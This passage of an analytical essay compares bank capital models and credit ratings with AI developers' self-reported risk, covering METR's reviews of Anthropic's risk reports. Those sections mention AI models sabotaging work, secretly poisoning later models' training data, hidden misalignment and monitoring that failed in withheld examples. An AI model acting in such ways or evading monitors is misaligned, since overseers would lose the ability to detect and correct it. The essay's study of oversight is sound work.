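Banks also estimate the risk that their borrowers will default. From 2007, the largest banks in Germany could use these estimates to set capital requirements for their loans, but they moved their loans to the new system gradually. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm when reporting a higher chance of default would raise the capital requirement for only one of them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such pairs in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. For the same firm in the same year, the reported chance of default was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement.

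If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on similar loans under the old system, which suggests that they knew about the risk. However, they generally didn't lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a loan changed systems, and the underestimation was worse for new loans. The rules may therefore have affected how banks built and used their models more than they led anyone to alter a particular figure.

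Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States, using 14,870 loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default on the same loans, with differences of up to one percentage point across banks' portfolios. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that these banks were just less worried about risk in general. It was also stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less.

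Not all disagreement between banks is strategic. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks often gave quite different risk estimates for the same loan, but only a few gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the others.

A regulator would struggle to catch this kind of understatement by counting defaults. The typical German loan had a 0.38% chance of default in a year. If a bank with 1,000 such loans understated that chance by 22%, its figures would imply about 3.0 defaults a year, when it should expect 3.8. One extra default would not prove that the bank had understated its risk, and many defaults happen together in recessions, when a bank can blame the economy.

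### The new rules and the output floor

The Basel Committee has since revised its rules for trading risk in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Banks that use their own models must now report the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, based on a period of severe market stress. The multiplier falls to 1.5, though the surcharge can raise it to as much as 2. Supervisors still count exceptions against value-at-risk, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers tests of individual trading desks.

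A separate rule, the output floor, limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The committee publishes standard formulas for each type of risk, and a bank's total must be at least 72.5% of what those formulas give. If they give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the regulator uses 72.5. The bank then gains nothing by lowering its estimate further. But the regulator also treats a bank with a true risk of 50 the same as one with a true risk of 70, because it gives no weight to differences between estimates below the floor.

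Countries have been slow to adopt these rules. In March 2026, American regulators replaced a controversial 2023 plan with three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The proposals reject the output floor, leaving the EU with difficult decisions about its own, Wilkes (2026) reports in *Europe's next chore*. They also set no deadline, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) note in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. In June the European Commission delayed the new trading rules by three years to see what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). It was still working on the final version in December, Wilkes (2026) reports in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

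Some banks have stopped using their own models to report risk to regulators. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which already follow the new rules, both chose the standard formulas. According to Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, the EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage banks there to use their own models. If a regulator makes self-reporting unattractive enough, by discounting banks' estimates or requiring tests and paperwork, a bank with an alternative may take it, and the regulator then learns less about what the bank believes.

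### How far the comparison reaches AI

AI developers also estimate their own risk with methods they largely choose themselves, and an overseer could apply a fixed upward adjustment to the results. Multiplying the reported risk, as bank regulators do, would give developers more reason to understate it. The banking evidence also suggests considering a developer's circumstances when it reports, as well as its past reports. The banks that looked cautious in calm years understated their risk when they were short of capital, and an AI developer that is running out of money or falling behind its rivals could face similar pressure.

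The biggest difference between the two cases is that a bank's trading-risk estimates are scored against 250 results a year. A bank that understates its trading risk by 20% will probably have enough exceptions within a year to attract a surcharge. AI catastrophes are too rare to test a developer's reports this way, so in this respect AI risk reports are more like banks' loan estimates. AI overseers also have no standard formula to use when they reject a developer's figure, so they can't easily copy the output floor or threaten to withdraw permission for self-assessment.

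The loan studies offer two ways to look for bias without waiting for a disaster. Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same loan. An overseer could likewise ask several developers to assess the same openly available AI model and see whose methods consistently produce the lowest risk estimates. This would reveal lenient methods, but it could miss bias that appears only when developers assess their own products.

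Behn and colleagues instead compared the risks banks reported with the interest rates they charged. An overseer could similarly compare a developer's reported risk with its behavior, for example by checking whether it restricts its own staff's access to a model it describes as low-risk. A mismatch wouldn't prove the report was dishonest, since a developer may take precautions against risks it considers unlikely, but it would give the overseer good reason to ask questions.

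## Credit ratings

An overseer that doesn't trust a company's account of its own risk can ask an outsider to assess it. Investors and financial regulators have long relied on credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch to judge the risk of bonds. These agencies assess other companies, whereas the banks and AI developers in the earlier cases assess themselves. But the company that wants the rating usually pays for it, so the agency has a reason to please that company as well as to keep investors' trust. An AI evaluator that a developer chooses and pays is in much the same position.

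### How a bond rating works

A company that sells a bond promises to repay investors later, with interest. A rating sums up how likely the company is to break that promise and how much investors would then get back. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for bonds already in default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk".

Rating agencies once charged the investors who read their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for readers to share ratings without paying. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond, while investors read the ratings for free.

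Regulators made ratings more influential by writing them into their rules. Some pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a small difference in rating can exclude a bond from many portfolios. Under an American rule from 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities it held, but $8 if the rating was BBB. The lower requirement applied whether or not the bank believed the rating, so the bank had less reason to be sceptical than other readers.

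Finance writers call an overly generous rating "inflated", but in terms of reported risk it is a case of deflation, because it understates the danger.

### Choosing the kindest of several honest raters

Ratings can be too generous even if every agency reports what it believes. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers that collect several ratings and publish only the best.

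Suppose a bond's true risk is 5, and each agency is equally likely to put it at 4 or 6. A single agency is right on average. But if the issuer can collect two ratings and publish the lower one, the published rating will be 6 only a quarter of the time and will average 4.5.

The bias grows when agencies disagree more, as they probably will about a complex security. The table compares the simple bond with a complex one. Both have a true risk of 5, but each agency puts the complex bond's risk at 2 or 8.

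| Ratings the issuer collects | Average published risk, simple bond | Average published risk, complex bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 2.75 |

The issuer of the complex bond also has more reason to shop for ratings. After a first rating of 8, a second agency has an even chance of giving a figure 6 lower, so a second rating is worth 3 on average. After a 6 for the simple bond, a second rating is worth only 1. If another rating costs the equivalent of 2, only the complex bond's issuer will ask for one. Published ratings can therefore become less reliable as securities become more complex, even if no agency lowers its standards.

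Fining agencies for false ratings wouldn't help, because every agency believes its own rating. An investor who knew that the complex bond's issuer had collected three ratings could add 2.25 back and be right on average. But the issuer can withhold the ratings it rejected, and an investor who sees only one rating can't tell whether there were others. An AI developer would cause the same problem if it sounded out three evaluators and commissioned a public report from the most reassuring one.

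### Shading a rating to win business

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model rating agencies that knowingly understate risk. Such an agency weighs the fee it can earn now against the business it will lose if the security fails and investors stop trusting the agency.

To simplify, suppose a good rating would let the issuer sell a risky security for $10 million more if every investor believed it, and the agency can charge half of the issuer's gain. If 40% of investors take ratings at face value and the rest see through them, a false rating earns the agency $2 million. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of costing the agency $30 million in future business. That expected loss of $3 million exceeds the fee, so the agency stays honest. If 80% of investors were trusting, the fee would be $4 million and the agency would give the false rating.

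Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies give more generous ratings when more investors are trusting or when the agencies' reputations are less at risk. Both conditions are likely in a boom, when few securities fail. In their model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than one, because issuers unhappy with one agency can turn to the other.

To address shading, Bolton and colleagues would make issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating, so that the fee no longer depends on the result. They would also require every rating to be disclosed, which addresses shopping. For AI, Charnock and colleagues favour a ban on payment that depends on the result, which would address shading but not shopping.

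### Generous ratings for complex debt

The most damaging mistakes involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool's income in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get paid first. If that tranche makes up 70% of the CDO, the pool has to lose more than 30% of its value before they lose anything. The bigger the top tranche, the smaller the loss needed to reach it, so the agency's main decision is how much of the CDO can be rated AAA.

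Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the rating decisions of one of the three main agencies with the agency's own calculations. Their data covered 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including how large an AAA tranche the agency's model allowed for each. The agency could depart from its model, and 84% of the time it did so in the issuer's favour. On average it added 12.1% of the CDO to the AAA tranche, according to the 2009 version of the paper.

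The agency enlarged the AAA tranche most for the CDOs that looked worst in the model. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, the model allowed an average of 42.6% of the pool and the agency allowed 69.4%, which cut the cushion from about 57% to 31%. For the fifth with the largest, the model already allowed about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing. AAA tranches therefore ended up similar in size even when the CDOs behind them were quite different. This is close to pooling, since investors would have struggled to tell the better CDOs from the worse ones by their ratings.

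The agency also applied its AAA standard leniently. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that, after accounting for both kinds of leniency, the average AAA tranche had only enough cushion for a BBB rating. In the 2009 version of their paper, they estimated the resulting overvaluation at $86 billion.

Analysts may depart from a model because they know something it leaves out, rather than as a favour to the issuer. Griffin and Tang checked some possible factors, such as the CDO manager's experience and insurance against losses, and these didn't explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate. That doesn't establish why the analysts were generous. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the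 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence of the company compromising its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined over two million emails from the agencies, and only a few were embarrassing. Analysts who sincerely expected house prices to keep rising could have made many of the same decisions.

Ratings shopping could also have produced some of this pattern. A bank arranging a CDO could pay a small fee to drop an agency it disagreed with and try another, so deals that this agency judged harshly may never have entered the data. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions.

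Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found evidence that shopping was not the whole explanation. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. An agency was also more likely to depart from its model in the issuer's favour when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Honest agencies would have had no reason to match a competitor's leniency. Both shopping and shading probably occurred, but shading looks more important for the AAA tranches.

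### What a third agency did to company ratings

Many regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used this growth to test the idea on ordinary companies, looking at what happened to S&P's and Moody's ratings in the industries where Fitch grew most.

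When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies rated about one company in five one step higher than they otherwise would have. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the estimate to about one in nine, with weaker statistical support. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. This matters more to careful investors than a one-step shift in the rating scale, because they can correct for the shift but can't recover a distinction that agencies no longer make.

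Shopping is an unlikely explanation in this market. S&P and Moody's rate almost every bond that American companies sell to the public, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by taking its business to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that an agency could protect by being accurate. In the earlier model of repeated reports, this lowers v, the value of credibility, and so makes honesty less worthwhile.

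Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by using only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market shares would have predicted, and by checking that companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The finding that competition makes agencies more generous is therefore fairly uncertain.

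The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

Competition seems to work better when readers find out quickly who was right. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose forecasts can be checked within months. Credit ratings are harder to check because agencies often rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures. Judgements about catastrophic AI risk are even harder to check, so giving developers more AI evaluators to choose from may not make their reports more accurate.

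### How much investors discounted the ratings

Issuers openly paid the agencies, and some investors allowed for it. Agencies had more reason to be generous to large issuers, which brought them more business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. A higher yield means a lower price, so investors were discounting large issuers' ratings, including AAA ones.

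Investors were right to discount securities from large issuers. When the market fell, these securities lost more of their value than those from small issuers, even though they had started out cheaper. This suggests that the discount was too small. But a single crash is weak evidence of this, because even a fair discount for a rare disaster looks too small after the disaster happens.

The losses on CDOs are harder to explain if investors discounted ratings enough. *Credit Rating Crisis* reports that by October 2008, Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debt, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and the investment bank Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. These companies were experienced with ratings, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch even arranged CDOs. Much of the correction to CDO prices came only after the losses had begun.

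Capital rules may have made the problem worse. Banks that needed AAA securities to meet these rules had a reason to buy the highest-yielding ones, which would tend to be the ones other investors trusted least.

### Stricter penalties, stricter ratings

The US Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which exposed agencies to more liability for their ratings. Among other things, the act made it easier for investors to sue an agency that had recklessly failed to investigate what it was rating.

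Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the Act. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) gives the main figures, which cover 2006 to 2012. After the Act, agencies rated bonds as junk 20% more often and issued nearly twice as many false warnings, while stock and bond prices fell only about half as much following a downgrade.

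An agency can respond to a penalty in this way without becoming any less careful. Suppose it thinks a company has a probability p of defaulting. If it gives no warning and the company defaults, it loses L through lawsuits and lost trust. If it warns and the company survives, it loses K, perhaps because an annoyed client leaves. Warning is the better choice when

p > K/(K + L).

With K = 1 and L = 9, the agency warns when the chance of default is above 10%. If a new law raises L to 19, it warns at anything above 5%. The agency knows no more about any company than before, but it warns about more of them, so each warning is weaker evidence of trouble. Lawmakers might accept this if they thought missed defaults were far worse than false alarms.

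Dimitrov and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on Morris's model of advisers who worry about their reputations. After the crisis, investors suspected agencies of being too generous, so even an unbiased agency could protect its reputation by rating harshly. The changes were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share and where S&P and Moody's therefore had more reputation to protect. Legal liability alone wouldn't obviously explain this difference, because the law was the same in every industry.

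Another part of the Act could account for some of the weaker reaction to downgrades. The Act removed an exemption that had let companies give agencies information they hadn't told the public. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) describes a study of 2006 to 2014, which found that agencies became more likely to issue downgrades after companies announced their earnings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) adds that the loss of private bad news made downgrades less timely. If investors already knew the bad news, a downgrade would move prices less. However, the agencies say they still get private information, and if they do, this effect may be small.

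The result may not hold for every kind of bond either. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, also compared price reactions before and after the Act. They found that its effect depended on the bond's complexity, and that ratings became more informative in some cases. The study of governments' ratings is also more favourable to regulation, since it found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to give generous ratings to win market share.

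Excessive caution also does harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings, which had the most to lose from another downgrade, borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar unrated companies.

Dodd-Frank also required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. According to *The Game Changer*, companies near the line between junk and investment grade then became less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about which side of the line a company belonged on, the third rating also had much less effect on its borrowing costs than before. This suggests that companies had been buying the extra rating partly to satisfy the rules and that investors learned relatively little about the risk from it.

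### When readers correct for strictness

Agencies may have started to become stricter long before 2010. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) estimates that a company with the same characteristics would have been rated three steps lower in 2009 than in 1985. A drop of three steps takes a company from BBB, which is investment grade, to BB, which is junk. Defaults declined over the period, so the companies don't seem to have become riskier in ways the estimate missed.

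If this is right, agencies were getting stricter with ordinary companies while they were being generous to CDOs. Ordinary companies published accounts that outsiders could use to check a rating, while CDO issuers could withhold information and were often large repeat customers. So an agency's record on one kind of rating was a poor guide to its behaviour on another, and the same could be true of AI evaluators.

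Investors partly corrected for rating agencies' strictness. Baghai and colleagues report that the companies most affected by it paid less to borrow than other companies with the same rating. In the terms used for risk reports, the investors applied a negative additive correction. The affected companies still borrowed less, held more cash and grew more slowly.

*The myth of tightening credit rating standards* disputes that standards have tightened. It attributes most of the apparent tightening to predicting companies' ratings from their stock market value and share price volatility. If share prices rise everywhere, a model that links higher market value to lower risk will predict better ratings for all companies, and agencies that haven't changed their standards will look stricter. When the study measured each company's risk relative to the average company, it found little evidence of growing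 strictness. The lower borrowing costs don't settle the dispute, since investors would probably charge less to a company with a high market value and a steady share price anyway.

A lawmaker who wants accuracy could penalise false warnings as well as missed defaults. In the example above, doubling both K and L leaves the agency's cutoff at 10% but doubles what it gains by finding out which companies are in trouble. Penalising false warnings is feasible for bonds because a company's survival for years after a warning is some evidence that the warning was wrong. It would be harder for AI. If an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous, the developer adds safeguards and nothing happens, the warning may have been false or it may have prevented a disaster. An overseer would have to judge such a warning by the evidence the evaluator had at the time.

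## What AI developers gain from being believed, and what checks of their reports found

An AI developer has more mixed interests than a company selling a bond, which wants everyone to think the bond is safe. Reporting a low risk helps the developer avoid restrictions, but the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to criminals and to the companies that want to fix those flaws. The developer may therefore want the regulator to think its model is weak and investors to think it is powerful.

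A developer can also gain from a high estimate of risk if the estimate leads to rules that hurt its rivals more. A licence that costs $50 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a developer with annual sales of $5 billion, and all the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $50 million. The larger developer would want the regulator to think that AI in general is dangerous but that its own models are under control. It could exaggerate its warnings about the technology and understate the risk in its own reports.

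### One report, two audiences

A public report reaches regulators and investors at the same time, which can make it more honest than a private one. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed why in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989).

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is powerful or weak, and nobody else can check. If people believe the model is powerful, the developer attracts investment but has to pay 3 for safeguards. The investment is worth 5 to the developer if the model is powerful, but only 2 if it is weak, because investors will soon be disappointed.

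In private letters, either developer would tell the regulator that its model is weak, to avoid losing 3, and tell investors that it is powerful, so neither audience would learn anything. In a public report, the developer with the powerful model gains 5 and loses 3 by calling it powerful, so it tells the truth. The developer with the weak model would gain 2 and lose 3 by making the same claim, so it also tells the truth.

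The result depends on the numbers, as the table shows.

| Value of investment if the model is powerful | Value of investment if it is weak | Cost of safeguards | What developers say in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | The truth |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | Always "weak" |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Always "powerful" |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | Always "weak" |

In the last row, investors learn less from a public report than they would from a private letter. They could have believed the letter, because a developer with a weak model would lose 1 by misleading them, perhaps through lawsuits. But a developer that publicly admits having a powerful model has to pay 3 for safeguards to get an investment worth 2, so it keeps quiet. Farrell and Gibbons also showed that this loss of information can't happen if the developer would be truthful with each audience in private, because it then has no reason to lie to both together.

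Developers can escape some of this discipline by claiming both that a model is very capable and that its safeguards work. Investors care mostly about the first claim and regulators about both, so a developer can impress investors and reassure regulators in the same document. The discipline works best when a single fact matters to both audiences, such as how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. A large speedup suggests commercial success to an investor and a loss of control to a regulator.

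### Whether warnings are a sales pitch

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products. An expert at Trinity College Dublin called one of Anthropic's warnings a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*). Irish experts also questioned the evidence that advanced AI could escape human control.

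Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about AI can work as advertising whether or not the person giving it intends that. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real. But a technology that could wipe out civilisation also sounds as if it could easily handle office work such as email, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering very large stock-market listings.

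Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Having just left the company, Coxon has less reason to promote it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down that month, which seems an unlikely way to increase sales. But a slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead, so his request doesn't settle whether the warnings are marketing.

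An overseer can weigh a developer's warning without knowing whether it is sincere, by estimating how likely the developer would have been to give the same warning if the danger were small. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an even chance of serious danger. Developers would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. After a warning, the chance of danger rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The commercial motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the overseer should still be a little more worried than before.

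Some disclosures are much harder to explain as advertising. A claim that a model is frighteningly clever may attract customers, but few would be impressed to learn that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had missed a large number of contractor chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz credited the company with disclosing alarming facts in its August report when it didn't have to. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to admit to all of them.

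Treating warnings as hype can also lead outsiders to underestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up research. Many outsiders were still surprised in November when METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A reader who expected 1.2 and gave half weight to an insider's claim of 2 would have settled on 1.6. Believing the insider fully would have brought the reader closer to METR's figure.

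### The June export controls

If a developer reports that its product has alarming abilities, the government may take it off the market. Something like this happened to Anthropic in June 2026, although the reasons are unclear.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after what Miller describes as a review of national security concerns (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

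The government's reasons for the order are unclear. Chen reports that Anthropic disputed the rationale for the order, but Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the government never explained it. Perhaps officials gave a general justification without the evidence behind it. Zafar also notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the order may have had more to do with the company's relations with the government than with anything Anthropic had written about its models.

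There is no clear evidence that Anthropic's reports contributed to the order. The August risk report could not have, because it came out two months later. Officials might have read the February report or the models' system cards, but they don't seem to have said that they relied on them. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the government punished candour.

If a government restricts a model without saying why, other companies have to guess the reason, and some may guess that the developer disclosed too much. A clear explanation would help, even if it were unflattering to the government, because developers could see whether a more reassuring report would have changed the decision.

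In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It therefore doesn't appear to have responded to the order by making its report more reassuring. This is only weak evidence that the order had no effect on its reporting, because the models had also changed and nobody can know what Anthropic would have reported without the order.

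### When candour leads to tighter rules

Soviet factory managers often avoided exceeding their production targets by much, because planners would then raise the next year's target. Economists called this the ratchet effect, and it applies to any organisation that uses what people reveal to set stricter terms for them later.

An AI developer could face the same problem after finding a gap in its safeguards. Suppose that telling the overseer leads to a new rule that costs the developer 5 a year, or 50 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the gap comes to light anyway, in which case the developer bears the cost of the rule plus 100 in fines and lost trust. Saying nothing therefore costs 0.2 × 150, or 30 on average, which is less than the 50 it would lose by reporting, so the developer keeps quiet.

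If the overseer promised lighter terms to developers that come forward, worth 25 instead of 50, the developer would report the gap. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Forgiving those who report problems works less well for AI models than for pilots' mistakes. A regulator can forgive a pilot without leaving anyone in danger, but an overseer that learns a model is dangerous usually needs to restrict it. The overseer can waive the fine for a late or embarrassing disclosure and help pay for the fix, but it can't promise to ignore the danger, so developers will still have something to lose by being candid.

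Rivals that reveal less make the problem worse. A developer that admits to faulty filters can look worse than one that says nothing about its filters, even though the silent one may have the same fault. A sceptical reader would instead assume that silent developers have faults too. Mowshowitz reacted similarly to the August report: he already expected serious mistakes, so he thought better of Anthropic for listing them.

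### The February report

The most detailed public checks of a developer's risk reports are METR's reviews of Anthropic. In the first, a 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. The assessment covered nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, including secretly poisoning the training data of later models and interfering with government decisions. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

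In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic had published the report on February 11. By March 3 it had given METR a revised version, which METR expected it to publish in some form. So an outside review can change a report even when the developer has no legal duty to act on the review.

METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, where the company judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

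Most of the criticism was about Anthropic's survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey had too few participants, poor framing, and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It recommended a larger survey with finer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

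Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring than it was. This mistake mattered much less than the small size of the survey. Even if all 16 participants had said no, the result would be unsurprising, at the usual 5% level, if up to 17% of a large workforce would have said yes. With 15 answers, the limit would be 18%. One error in the company's favour is also not evidence of bias, since a careless mistake could have had the same effect.

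METR's more basic objection to the argument was that Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model could speed research up a great deal before reaching that point. A company whose staff work several times faster with AI could still truthfully say that the model can't replace them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. By May it also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still called the report's argument inadequate.

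METR's review of Anthropic's risk estimate is hard to fit into a model where an overseer corrects a single number. METR didn't adjust the company's estimate upward. It gave Anthropic's argument little weight and reached much the same estimate from other evidence. If that evidence had been worrying, METR could have ended up disagreeing with Anthropic.

### The misalignment review

In an October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the misalignment section of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they gave a different reason.

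Anthropic's case had eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

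The reason a model's risk is low matters because safety that depends on limited ability is temporary. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it did. The risk is then 0.1%. If the next model has the same chance of dangerous goals but a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 3%. An overseer told only that the first model's risk was "low" would have no warning of this increase, whereas one that knew the reason would know to watch for gains in ability.

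The public version of the report was also more reassuring than the internal one in at least one respect. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the evaluators thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it, but without them public readers would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

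Anthropic's higher misalignment rating is evidence against strategic underreporting. Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts two upward revisions among the report's four kinds of risk, this one and a second that followed the discovery that the bioweapon filters had been off. A developer determined to report the lowest defensible risk would have made only the second revision, if either.

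However, moving from "very low" to "low" may have done Anthropic little harm, since neither rating suggested that it should withdraw a model. A better test of its willingness to report bad news would be a case in which a slightly higher risk estimate crossed a threshold the company had set in advance.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report contained such a case. The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

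According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up already exceeded 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

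The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, so a penalty for false statements would have done little to change it. But it could easily mislead. A reader who took it to mean that any speed-up from 1.2 to 2 was equally likely would have estimated 1.6, well below 1.97. Bertomeu and Cheynel distinguish penalties for untruth from penalties for misleading, and only the second kind would have given the company a reason to add that the figure was close to 2.

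The public statement also left out the uncertainty. If the company's estimate had been 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and normally distributed errors, the true figure would have had a 40% chance of being at least 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance somewhat. Still, a reader told "we think it's slightly more likely than not that we are below the threshold" would have been much more alert than one told "not yet".

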